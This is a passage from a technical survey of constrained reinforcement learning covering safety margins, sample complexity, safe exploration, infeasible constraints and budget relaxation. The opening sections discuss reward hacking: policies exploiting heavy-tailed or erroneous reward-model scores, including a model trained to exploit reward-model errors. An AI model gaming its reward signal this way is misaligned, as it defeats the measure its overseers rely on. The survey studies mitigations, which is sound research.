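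Kwa and colleagues note that a reward can't be truly heavy-tailed over a finite set of responses, so their concern is rewards that look heavy-tailed over a very wide range. They looked for this in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a chat model, and its scores on random sequences were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail. The smaller model's scores were roughly normal on 30,000 random sequences.

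Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. The chat model would produce that sequence with a probability of only about e^(−1340). Using it for 1% of responses would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35. This small gain for a large divergence is the opposite of the theorem's heavy-tailed case. However, the search covered a tiny part of all sequences, and light tails do not rule out harmful errors. Their positive result for light tails also requires the error to be independent of usefulness, which they think is false in practice.

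Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

D_α(π) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_ref[(π/π_ref)^α].

Here E_ref is the average over the reference model's responses. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. A higher α puts more weight on responses that the new policy makes much more likely than the reference model does. For the heavy tail in the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 at the first threshold and 18.4 at the second. It rises as the extreme responses become rarer, while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

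Zhang and colleagues proved that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in expected reward. They assume that, for the reference model's responses, the probability of a reward more than t from its average is at most 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some K. Tails with θ below 1 are heavy. The maximum gain is then a constant times

2^(1/θ) · (D_α(π) + another constant)^(1/θ) + 2.

The bound is finite for every θ, but it increases quickly as θ falls. It doesn't shrink to zero as the policy approaches the reference, and it doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/t³. It applies to the learned reward, so it rules out runaway scores but doesn't guarantee that the responses are useful.

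To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on artificially heavy-tailed rewards. They raised the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10, which kept the ranking of responses the same. They estimated true quality with a larger reward model that was not used in training. Its scores rose and then collapsed during training with the KL penalty, but mostly rose and then leveled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty, because all runs used the same weight and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than the KL divergence. In another experiment, which trained a model to exploit errors in a reward model, the Rényi penalty again led to fewer extreme rewards.

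A Rényi penalty would also change the example with a budget of zero harm. With order 2 and the same weight of 0.1, the best policy gives the harmful response with probability exactly 0 once λ reaches 1.2. A finite multiplier is then optimal, although the problem still has no margin.

Developers could instead bound the reward by clipping it. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce errors when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one.

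## What a small safety margin costs in data and in violations

A small Slater constant adds almost nothing to the data a learner needs if the policy it returns may exceed the budget slightly. If the policy must stay within budget, the worst-case data requirement grows with the inverse square of the Slater constant. To stay within budget during learning as well, the learner needs a strictly feasible policy before it starts.

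In what follows, ζ is the Slater constant.

### The relaxed and zero-violation targets

Liu and colleagues proved rates for both targets. Their learner plays episodes of H steps in a problem with S states and A actions, and every reward and cost lies between 0 and 1. To come within ε of the best feasible reward, it needs about

- SAH³/ε² episodes if the returned policy may exceed the budget by ε, and
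- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes if it may not exceed the budget at all.

Both rates leave out constants and logarithms. The first equals the known minimum for problems without any constraint, so the constraint requires essentially no extra data under the relaxed target. The second is larger by a factor of H²/ζ². With H = 20, this factor is 400 at ζ = 1 and 40,000 at ζ = 0.1.

With 100 states, 5 actions, H = 20 and ε = 1 (5% of the largest possible total reward), reaching the relaxed target takes about 4 million episodes, regardless of the Slater constant.

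| Slater constant ζ | ζ as a share of H | Extra factor | Episodes for zero violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4 | 16 million |
| 1 | 5% | 400 | 1.6 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 40,000 | 160 billion |

The extra factor depends only on ζ/H, the margin as a share of the largest possible total cost. A loose bound on the cost makes the same margin a smaller share, which increases the factor. If the thermostat's margin of 2.7 percentage points in the Indiana house were the largest achievable, the factor would be about 1,400 on a scale from 0 to 100% dissatisfied. If an engineer knew that dissatisfaction always stays between 5% and 30%, rescaling the cost to that range would reduce the factor to about 86.

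### Where the extra factor comes from

Suppose the learner can estimate the expected cost of the policies it considers to within e, which takes about SAH³/e² episodes. A policy with an estimated cost of exactly d may then have a true cost of d + e. The relaxed target allows this if e ≤ ε. Under the zero-violation target, the learner must use a tighter budget d − δ, with δ ≥ e.

Tightening the budget costs reward. One way to meet the tighter budget is to toss a weighted coin before each episode, follow the safest policy with probability δ/ζ, and follow the optimal policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most

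(1 − δ/ζ) d + (δ/ζ)(d − ζ) = d − δ.

The agent loses at most H in reward when the coin selects the safest policy, so the expected loss is at most Hδ/ζ. Liu and colleagues choose δ = ζε/(2H), which limits this loss to ε/2. The cost estimates then have to be accurate to about ζε/H instead of ε. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so the extra accuracy multiplies the number of episodes by H²/ζ².

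For the relaxed target, their algorithm loosens the budget by ε/2 instead. Every policy that meets the original budget then has a margin of at least ε/2 in the loosened problem, which bounds the multiplier independently of ζ.

A small margin ζ also increases computation. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* covers discounted problems, where 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. Its algorithm solves an ordinary Markov decision process after each multiplier update. The number of updates is of order 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴) for the relaxed target and 1/((1 − γ)⁶ζ⁴ε²) for zero violation. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, these expressions equal 160,000 for the relaxed target and, for zero violation, 64 million at ζ = 1 and 640 billion at ζ = 0.1.

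These are worst-case figures, and a small margin is not always a serious problem. In the two-action example with d = 0.1001, the Slater constant is 0.0001, but the best feasible reward is also about 0.0001, so always playing careful loses almost nothing. The loss from tightening is at most δ times the optimal multiplier of the tightened problem, which is 10/9 here. A small margin becomes a serious problem when a policy just over budget earns much more than the safest policy.

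### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* illustrates the difficulty with a single choice between two actions. If the constraint is written as a limit d on expected cost, the first action has reward H and cost d + ζ, and the second has reward 0 and cost d − ζ. The best policy takes each action half the time and earns H/2 on average.

Now suppose the learner overestimates the second action's cost by e and knows everything else exactly. To meet the budget on its own estimates, it has to play the second action with probability

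ζ/(2ζ − e), or roughly 1/2 + e/(4ζ).

With H = 20, ζ = 1 and e = 0.1, this probability is 0.526 and the reward falls from 10 to about 9.5. Lowering ζ to 0.1 with the same error raises the probability to 1 and cuts the reward to 0. An underestimate of the same size would make the learner play the first action too often and exceed the budget.

The proof of the formal lower bound uses a problem in which this effect is hidden among many actions. The agent starts at the root of a tree whose branches each lead to a gate. At each gate, it can enter a room that gives a reward of 1 per step until it leaves, or go to a safe state that gives no reward. The rooms put the agent over budget by an amount of order ζ, while the safe state leaves it under budget by ζ, so the best policy mixes the best room with the safe state.

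Actions in the rooms differ only in how likely the agent is to stay for another step. In the base problem, one room is slightly better than the rest. In each of SA variants, a different action in another room is better still. The longer stay reduces the room's excess cost by an amount of order (1 − γ)ζε. Its direct effect on reward is similarly small, so a learner without a constraint could ignore it. With the constraint, the lower excess cost lets the agent enter the room more often, which changes the achievable reward by at least ε.

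A learner that succeeds on every variant has to test all SA actions closely enough to detect a difference of (1 − γ)ζε. If it takes too few samples of one action, the data from the base problem and from that action's variant look so alike that it too often returns the base problem's answer for the variant. Each test needs about 1/((1 − γ)³((1 − γ)ζε)²) samples, for a total of

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

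This matches the paper's upper bound for the zero-violation target, up to logarithms. The relaxed target needs only SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples.

These results assume a simulator that can produce a next state from any state and action. An online learner has to reach a state before it can learn about it. The lower bound still applies to online learners because a simulator can generate whole episodes, so any online algorithm that beat the bound could also beat it with a simulator. Liu and colleagues use this argument to transfer the bound to their setting.

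The learner also needs to know roughly how large ζ is, to decide how much to tighten the budget. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* gives a procedure for one constraint. It starts with a guess of 1/(1 − γ) and halves it each round, taking enough samples to estimate the lowest achievable cost to within the current guess. It stops once the estimated gap between this cost and the budget is at least nine times the guess.

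The procedure estimates ζ to within 20% with high probability, using about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) samples. With γ = 0.95, ε = 1, 500 state-action pairs and ζ = 0.1, this is about 400 million samples, compared with 160 billion for the main task. If there is no margin, ζ is zero and the procedure would keep halving its guess forever.

### Long-run averages, large state spaces and several constraints

Wei and colleagues extended the comparison to long-run averages. Their rates depend on two properties of the problem instead of a horizon. The bias span h measures how much a policy's total reward or cost can depend on the starting state, and the transient time B bounds how long the agent takes to settle into the states it keeps returning to. Because average costs lie between 0 and 1, the extra factor for zero violation is 1/ζ². An average margin of 0.05 gives a factor of 400, the same as a margin of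 1 over 20 steps.

They also proved that the 1/ζ² factor is unavoidable. For the part of the rate that involves h, this holds even for algorithms that decide where to sample as they go, but for the part that involves B, their proof covers only algorithms that sample every state and action equally often.

Sample bounds that grow with the number of states are impractical for large problems, so Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, describe each state and action by n numerical features. They assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in these features. Requiring zero violation again multiplies their sample bound by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). They conjecture that the dependence on ζ is optimal but have not proved it for this setting.

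Their analysis also works as a rule for adding a constraint to an existing learning method. Suppose the method's errors in optimizing and evaluating policies are at most f. Under the relaxed target, the final policy loses at most 4f in reward and exceeds the budget by at most 6f. Under the zero-violation target, it can lose up to

16f / (ζ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.95, this is 320f at ζ = 1 and 3,200f at ζ = 0.1. The zero-violation guarantee also requires f to be at most ζ/6. A less accurate method does not have this guarantee, no matter how much reward the engineer gives up.

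Buckley and colleagues cover m constraints. Their data requirement grows in proportion to m for the relaxed target and to m³ for zero violation, so going from one constraint to ten multiplies it by 10 for the relaxed target and by 1,000 for zero violation. The m³ may come from the proof technique, which places the multipliers on a grid whose number of points grows exponentially with m. They point out that an earlier method needs only m times as much data for zero violation, although its data requirement grows faster with 1/(1 − γ).

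| Setting | Relaxed target | Zero-violation target | Is the dependence on ζ optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, with a simulator | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | Yes |
| Episodes of H steps, online | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | Yes |
| Long-run average, with a simulator | SA(B + h)/ε² | SA(B + h)/(ε²ζ²) | Yes, for equal sampling |
| Discounted, n linear features | n²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | n²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) | Conjectured |
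| Discounted, m constraints | mSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | m³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | Yes for m = 1 |

### Staying within budget while learning

The zero-violation target applies only to the policy the learner finally returns. The online algorithm of Liu and colleagues by design underestimates the cost of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration, so some of its training episodes can exceed the budget.

Avoiding this requires a stronger assumption. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both meet the constraint in every episode and have its average regret shrink to zero, even with a single decision per episode. The learner starts with no information about the costs, so any policy it picks in the first episode might be unsafe. Stradi and colleagues therefore assume that the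 learner is given a strictly feasible policy and its expected costs. They argue that applications usually have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint, but a heating system that does nothing in winter would let the building get too cold.

Their algorithm mixes the known policy with new candidates. Before each episode, it picks a promising candidate and computes a cautious upper estimate w of the candidate's cost. If w exceeds the budget d, it plays the known policy with probability

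(w − d) / (w − β),

where β is the known policy's cost, and plays the candidate otherwise. The expected cost is then at most d. As the estimates improve, w falls and the algorithm plays the candidate more often.

In the two-action example with d = 0.2, suppose the candidate policy always plays fast and w = 1. If the known policy plays fast one time in ten, which leaves a margin of 0.01, the algorithm can try the candidate in only 1.2% of episodes. If the known policy always plays careful, the share rises to 11%. The guarantee holds on average over the random choice between the policies, so an episode in which the algorithm tries the candidate still incurs a cost of five times the budget.

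The margin of the known policy, ξ_0, thus determines how fast the learner can explore, and it can be much smaller than ζ. Zuo and Stradi studied how regret over T episodes depends on both. They allow the rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, while the costs follow a fixed distribution.

First, Zuo and Stradi improved the analysis of the existing algorithm. For margins below 1, Stradi and colleagues had bounded its regret by order √T/ξ_0², and the new analysis reduces this to order √T/ξ_0. By the mixing formula, the probability of playing the known policy is at most 1/ξ_0 times the probability of playing the candidate times the candidate's estimated excess cost. The algorithm rarely plays candidates with very uncertain costs, so the product of these last two quantities stays small, and its sum over all episodes grows only like √T.

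They then added their search for a fallback policy with a margin of at least ζ/2, which takes about 1/(ξ_0ζ) episodes. Total regret is of order

√T/ζ + 1/(ξ_0ζ).

The small initial margin now affects only a one-time loss that does not grow with T. Zuo and Stradi also proved that no algorithm that stays within budget in every episode can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

Stradi and colleagues offer another algorithm for when a safe policy exists but nobody knows it. The algorithm first spends a limited number of episodes searching for one. It does this by running two learning procedures against each other, one to reduce violations and one to pick out the most violated constraint. Total violation then stays below a constant that does not depend on T. According to Zuo and Stradi's comparison of the rates, this constant is of order 1/ζ⁴.

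The table gives the rates for T = 1 million, ξ_0 = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, ignoring all other factors.

| What the learner knows and does | Regret rate | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a safe policy, original analysis | √T/ξ_0² | 10 million | 0 |
| Knows a safe policy, improved analysis | √T/ξ_0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Knows a safe policy, searches for a safer one first | √T/ζ + 1/(ξ_0ζ) | 11,000 | 0 |
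| Knows only that a safe policy exists | √T/ζ² + 1/ζ⁴ | 110,000 | 10,000 |

In the two-action example, a learner that never earned any reward would lose only about 111,000 over a million episodes, so the first bound is useless there, and the second and fourth are barely better. Always playing fast would take 12,500 episodes to reach a total violation of 10,000. At ζ = 0.01, the constant 1/ζ⁴ would be 100 million, which is more violation than any policy in the example could accumulate in a million episodes.

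Regret still depends on the margin when an algorithm is allowed a few violations. Stradi and colleagues proved this for any algorithm whose total violation over T episodes grows more slowly than √T, which means that its average violation per episode falls faster than 1/√T. This fits the results for returned policies, where the margin drops out of the rate only if the policy may exceed the budget by about as much as it may fall short in reward.

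### Guarantees that begin after millions of episodes

A correct regret bound can still be too weak to be useful for any realistic amount of training. For the original mixing algorithm, the main term in Zuo and Stradi's full regret bound is H²S√(AT)/ξ_0, where ξ_0 is the initial margin and S counts the states at every step separately. Since regret cannot exceed HT, this term is informative only when the number of episodes T exceeds H²S²A/ξ_0². With H = 20, S = 100 and A = 5, that threshold is 20 million episodes for a margin of 1 and 2 billion for a margin of 0.1.

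Some theorems make a minimum margin an explicit condition. One analysis of an online primal-dual method, which permits violations during learning, guarantees regret and total violation of order √T only if

ζ ≥ T^(−1/8) · H · √(112m),

where m is the number of constraints. The condition looks mild because its right-hand side shrinks as T grows. But ζ can never exceed H, so the condition cannot hold until T^(1/8) is at least √(112m). That means T ≥ (112m)⁴, which is about 157 million episodes for one constraint and 2.5 billion for two.

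Even these figures assume the largest margin that is mathematically possible. In general, the condition requires

T ≥ (112m)⁴ · (H/ζ)⁸.

With one constraint, the number of episodes required rises to about 40 billion if the margin is half the maximum, and to about 1.6 × 10^16 if it is a tenth of the maximum.

Until the condition holds, the weaker rate of T^(3/4) applies to both regret and violation. At 157 million episodes, T^(3/4) is about 1.4 million, while √T is about 12,500. Cutting the bound on average violation per episode to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many episodes at the T^(3/4) rate, compared with 100 times as many at the √T rate.

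A heating system that runs one episode per day would take about 430,000 years to reach 157 million episodes. A simulator that runs 1,000 episodes per second would take less than two days, but with a safety margin of a tenth of the maximum, it would need about 500,000 years.

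## What training does when no policy meets the constraints

If some policy satisfies the constraints by only a small margin, learning is slow, but the optimal multiplier stays finite. If every policy exceeds the cost limit, a primal-dual method has no finite multiplier to converge to. The multiplier λ then rises for as long as training continues, and the agent ends up minimizing cost almost regardless of reward. Engineers can instead switch to updates that only reduce cost, or let the algorithm raise the limit subject to a penalty they set in advance.

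### The multiplier in the two-action example

Suppose the budget in the two-action example is d = 0.05. Even always playing careful has a cost of 0.1, so no policy is feasible. Playing fast exceeds the budget by 0.95, so with a step size of 0.1, each update raises λ by 0.095 while the policy plays fast. Starting from 0, λ passes 10/9 at the twelfth update. From then on the best response is careful, which still exceeds the budget by 0.05, so λ rises by 0.005 per update. After 10,000 updates it is about 51.

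With exact best responses, this does little harm. The agent always plays careful, which gets it as close to the budget as possible. If a second careful action had the same cost and a reward of 0.3, the agent would choose it, because the agent still prefers the higher reward when policies have equal cost.

Learned policies are less reliable. At λ = 51, an extra cost of 0.02 outweighs the whole range of rewards, so if the learner's cost estimates are off by that much, the errors determine which of the two careful actions it prefers. The gradients also grow with λ. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to the probability of playing fast is 1 − 0.9λ, which is 1 at the start of training and about −45 after 10,000 updates, so a learning rate that suited the start is then far too high.

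*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) avoids the growing gradients by reweighting reward and cost together, which keeps their combination bounded. Dividing the Lagrangian by 1 + λ does this. But at λ = 51 the weight on the reward is about 0.02, so the reward matters as little as before.

In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) simulated a robot monitoring three areas. The robot earned reward for time spent in one area and had to spend a minimum amount of time in each of the other two. They deliberately set minimums that no policy could meet. A standard primal-dual method produced a policy that did not monitor the reward area at all.

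A cap on λ stops its growth but makes infeasibility harder to notice. With a cap of 5, λ in the two-action example stops rising after about 780 updates. The policy and the reward are then constant too, as in a run that has converged. The only sign of trouble is that the cost stays at 0.1, twice the budget. A cap of 1 is worse, because the agent then chooses the fast action forever. The capped multiplier in the heat pump simulation of Liebeskind and colleagues was also a symptom of infeasibility.

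### Telling infeasibility from slow learning

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a negative value of the dual function D(λ) proves that the problem is infeasible. This is because D(λ) is never below the reward of a feasible policy, which would be at least 0. In the example, D(λ) = 1 − 0.95λ for λ up to 10/9. This is already negative at λ = 1.06, so the twelfth update is enough to show that no feasible policy exists.

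If D(λ) falls below the lowest possible reward, no policy meets the constraints. This proof requires a lower bound on reward, because without one no finite value of D(λ) would rule out a feasible policy. If every policy exceeds the limit by at least δ, D(λ) falls below that bound by the time λ exceeds the largest possible difference in reward divided by δ. When rewards differ by at most 1 and δ = 0.05, that threshold is 20.

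D(λ) is hard to know in practice because it is a maximum over all policies, and the learner has found only some of them. Suppose d = 0.2, which leaves a margin of 0.1, but the agent learns slowly and still plays fast one time in six. Its expected cost is 0.25, which is 0.05 over budget, so λ rises by 0.005 per update, as it does in the infeasible problem.

Some methods produce such a rise in the multiplier in every run. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, the constraint is a minimum level of success at the task. An untrained agent falls short of it, so the multiplier grows at first even if the minimum is easy to reach later. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related delay, in which the multiplier reacts late to changes in the policy, so it is too low for a while and then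 overshoots.

Noise can also hide a trend in λ or create the appearance of one. If each cost measurement has a standard deviation of 1, random errors move λ by about 0.1√n over n updates, while an excess of 0.05 moves it by 0.005n. The trend reaches twice the size of the noise only after 1,600 updates.

Averaging does not remove a systematic error. Zhang and colleagues train two cost estimators and use the larger estimate to avoid underestimating risk. If a method like this overestimated the cost of careful by 0.15 at d = 0.2, the multiplier would keep rising even though the problem is feasible.

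The excess cost is a better sign of infeasibility than the multiplier λ. The multiplier grows without bound in an infeasible problem, but also in a feasible problem with no finite optimal multiplier, such as the earlier one with reward a, cost a² and a budget of 0. The excess cost shrinks toward zero in that feasible problem, whereas it can never fall below δ in an infeasible one.

The growth of λ also depends on the step sizes. The convergence proof in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* requires steps that shrink over time, and a step size of 1/k at update k satisfies its conditions. With that step size, λ in the two-action example with d = 0.05 would be only about 2.1 after a million updates, so an engineer watching for a large multiplier would not notice that no policy meets the constraints.

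A more direct test is to train a second policy only to minimize cost. If this policy stays within budget, the original problem is feasible. If it does not, either the problem is infeasible or the training failed. Determining which requires a proven lower bound on the cost of every policy.

### Conflicting constraints

Two constraints can each be easy to meet but impossible to meet together. In the earlier version of the two-action example with a limit on delay, the cost budget of 0.2 keeps the probability p of playing fast at or below 0.111. If the delay budget drops from 0.9 to 0.8 hours, p must be at least 0.2, because the expected delay is 1 − p hours.

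Let λ_1 be the multiplier for cost and λ_2 the multiplier for delay. The agent plays fast when 1 − 0.9λ_1 + λ_2 is positive and careful when it is negative. Each multiplier pushes the agent toward breaking the other constraint, so both keep rising while the agent switches back and forth. The average policy depends on settings that look like technical details:

| Setting | Average probability of fast | Excess cost | Excess delay (hours) |
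|---|---|---|---|
| Same step size for both multipliers | 0.160 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Step size for cost ten times as large | 0.121 | 0.009 | 0.079 |
| Both multipliers capped at 100 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Cost capped at 100, delay at 50 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.089 |

In the two cases with caps, the agent breaks the constraint whose multiplier reaches its cap first. Units also affect how the agent trades off the two constraints. If the engineer measured delay in minutes and kept the same step size for both multipliers, delay would count 3,600 times as much, and the agent would meet the delay limit almost exactly by exceeding the cost limit.

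Augmented Lagrangian methods add a penalty on the squared violation to the usual Lagrange multiplier term. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* (Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor, 2025) proves that on infeasible convex problems these methods converge to solutions of the "closest feasible problem", which has the same objective but limits shifted by the smallest amount that makes them feasible. With one constraint and d = 0.05, the shifted limit is 0.1. With the conflicting limits on cost and delay, the smallest shift (measured by the sum of squares) gives the first row of the table.

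Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, extended this to constraints of unequal importance. They give each group of constraints its own penalty and shrink the ratio of the less important penalty to the more important one to zero. If the important constraints are feasible on their own, the method converges to a solution that satisfies them exactly, violates the others as little as possible, and only then optimizes the objective. If cost had priority in the example, the agent would play fast with probability 0.111, as in the last row. This convergence result also requires convexity and optimization that becomes more accurate each round.

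One test of the method uses a simulated car that learns from an expert driver. A pedestrian sometimes steps onto the road a short distance ahead. One constraint limits the car's total acceleration, and the other requires it to brake hard enough to stop in time. At speed v and distance x, stopping in time takes a deceleration of at least v²/(2x). A car moving at 10 meters per second, 10 meters from the pedestrian, must therefore brake at 5 meters per second squared or more. If the acceleration limit is 4 meters per second squared, no policy can satisfy both constraints.

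| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Learned, acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Learned, equal penalties | 14% |
| Learned, pedestrian safety first | 0% |

With equal penalties, the learned driver violated both constraints less than the expert did but fully satisfied neither. These results agree with the theory even though the neural network makes the problem non-convex. However, they come from a single toy example that tested imitation rather than learning from reward. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is convex in its occupancy measures, so the theory should carry over to methods that optimize those measures directly. The theory does not cover the usual updates of a neural network policy.

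Andrews and colleagues also cite an earlier imitation method in which the user sets a minimum return for the learned policy. Its developers reported that constraints could stay unsatisfied for a long time and make training unstable.

### Recovery steps

An algorithm can avoid diverging multipliers by using recovery steps instead of a multiplier. Whenever the policy exceeds its budget, a recovery step changes the policy only to reduce V_c. Once the policy is within budget, the algorithm goes back to improving the reward. With d = 0.2, the policy in the two-action example would hover around the best mixture. With d = 0.05, the agent would settle on always playing careful and never leave recovery.

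This keeps gradients moderate, since nothing multiplies the cost. But the algorithm never uses the reward again. If two careful actions had the same cost and rewards of 0 and 0.3, recovery steps would not favor the one with the higher reward.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) applies the same idea to single actions instead of policy updates. It trains a task policy only for reward and a recovery policy only to reduce the risk of a violation. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability that a proposed action leads to a violation. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations, so the robot does not have to cause every violation they learn from.

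The task policy also has to learn from steps at which the recovery policy took over. The researchers record these steps as if the task policy's proposed action had produced the result. Otherwise the task policy might keep proposing the same unsafe action without learning that doing so makes no progress on the task.

The experiments compared the method with five others on six simulated tasks and on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Measured by successes relative to constraint violations, the method was 2 to 20 times as efficient as the next best one in simulation and 3 times as efficient on the robot. These tests show that a separate recovery policy can help when safe actions exist. If every action is above the risk threshold, the recovery policy stays in control and the robot never finishes its task.

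### Letting the algorithm raise the budget

Another repair is to make the budget part of the optimization. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, developed this for supervised learning, and Ding and colleagues adapted it to CMDPs. The user chooses a price h(z) for raising the budget by z, and the algorithm solves

maximize V_r(π) − h(z) over π and z, subject to V_c(π) ≤ d + z.

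The price is zero at z = 0 and rises at an increasing rate. Unlike the small fixed relaxations in some proofs, z depends on how hard the constraint is to meet. Raising the budget slightly further gains reward at the rate λ and adds to the price at the rate h′(z). At an optimum in the interior of the allowed range, the two are equal:

h′(z) = λ.

With d = 0.05 and h(z) = 5z², this means 10z = 10/9, so z is about 0.11. The new budget is about 0.16, and the agent plays fast about 7% of the time.

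The algorithm finds z during training by adding one update to the usual two:

z ← z + η (λ − h′(z)), with step size η.

A high multiplier raises the budget, which slows the multiplier's growth. The theory still requires a margin, but only in the relaxed problem, where a large enough z provides one. In the example, the policy that always plays careful has a margin of 0.1 when z = 0.15. This gives a bound of 1.19 on the multiplier, close to the true value of 1.11.

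Ding and colleagues proved that the average violation and the average shortfall in reward minus the penalty for raising the budget both shrink as 1/√T over T rounds, the same rate as the ordinary method. They measure violation against the raised budget, so the guarantee does not limit z itself. A second version of their algorithm has a guarantee for the final policy and final z, under extra assumptions about the penalty and the optimal policies.

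In the robot simulation, the second version produced a policy that visited all three areas and earned more reward than the ordinary method, as expected with looser constraints. A smaller version of the task was more informative, because the algorithm relaxed the two minimums by different amounts, depending on how hard each was to meet. In a randomly generated problem with 20 states and 5 actions, a higher penalty on relaxation led to less relaxation, and the first version kept oscillating when the penalty was low.

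### Whether relaxation rewrites the safety requirement

A budget of 0.05 may come from a regulator or from what a machine can withstand, and an algorithm that raises it to 0.16 does not make the system safer. In the example, only 0.05 of the increase was unavoidable. The agent added the other 0.06 to earn more reward.

The algorithm also relaxes feasible constraints when the penalty for relaxation is quadratic, because the penalty's slope is zero at z = 0 and a small relaxation incurs almost no penalty. With d = 0.2 and h(z) = 5z², the algorithm would again choose z ≈ 0.11, even though a strictly feasible policy exists.

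If no policy meets the budget, every method that returns a policy exceeds it. With relaxation, the user at least sees the size of the excess and has to state in advance how heavily to penalize it. Hounie and colleagues note that a fixed penalty on violations amounts to a linear penalty on relaxation, and that a hard limit is the extreme case in which any relaxation has an infinite penalty. Capping the multiplier at Λ has the same effect as the linear penalty h(z) = Λz, where z is the amount of relaxation.

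A steeper price also limits the relaxation to what is necessary. The table compares the methods at d = 0.05:

| Method | Probability of fast | Expected cost | Expected reward | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, no cap | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | Grows forever |
| Primal-dual, cap of 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 5 |
| Primal-dual, cap of 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Recovery steps | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | None |
| Relaxation, h(z) = 5z² | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 1.11 |
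| Relaxation, h(z) = 50z² | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 5 |

To avoid relaxing budgets that are already feasible, the penalty h(z) needs a slope at z = 0 of at least the optimal multiplier. With h(z) = 2z + 5z², the algorithm would leave a budget of d = 0.2 unchanged and relax a budget of d = 0.05 by z = 0.05. But choosing this slope without trial and error requires an upper bound on the multiplier, and the usual bound depends on a known feasibility margin.

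The reply works for budgets that express a preference, such as a comfort target, but it is much weaker for limits that nobody may exceed. For such limits, it is more useful to find out that the problem is infeasible, and people should then decide whether to change the equipment, the task or the limit before anything runs.

### Feasibility state by state

A single budget averages over all starting states, so a few states from which no policy is safe can make the whole problem infeasible. Suppose a collision is unavoidable from one start in ten and the limit on the collision probability is 5%. A single multiplier would keep rising without limit, and the agent would become needlessly cautious from the other nine starts. Zhang and colleagues describe policies trained with a single multiplier as too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in dangerous ones.

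Reachability methods separate these states. Let g(s) measure how far state s violates the constraint, with negative values for states within the limit. The methods compute

V_g(s) = the smallest value, over all policies, of the largest g on the path from s.

If V_g(s) is zero or less, some policy keeps the agent safe from s onward. The formula uses the largest value on the path, so safe moments cannot offset dangerous ones.

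A car traveling at 10 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 10 meters to stop. If g is the car's position in meters past the point where it would hit an obstacle, then V_g is −2 from 12 meters away and 2 from 8 meters away, even though the car has not hit anything yet. From 8 meters away, no policy avoids the collision, but full braking reduces the impact speed from 10 to about 4.5 meters per second. A good policy should therefore pursue reward where safety is possible and minimize the violation elsewhere.

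Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, train policies this way from recorded data. They estimate V_g and use it to sort the recorded steps. They then train the policy to earn more reward on steps from feasible states and to reduce violations on steps from infeasible ones. No step combines the two aims, so the method needs no multiplier. It met the cost limits on every task they tested from a standard benchmark, and its returns were competitive with or better than those of other methods. Those limits apply to total cost, so the results do not show that the policies were safe in every state.

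The learned boundary can also be wrong. The formula scores a state as −1 if it has no cost and 25 if it does, and discounts the future. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, even a perfect estimate would classify a state as feasible if an unavoidable violation were 325 or more steps away. A discount factor closer to 1 increases this number of steps.

Other methods estimate whether the current policy stays safe, which is easier to learn than whether any policy could. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) gives each state a risk score between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the score is γ^N if the policy first violates a constraint after N steps, and 0 if it never does. A positive score does not prove that the state is infeasible, because a different policy might be safe from there.

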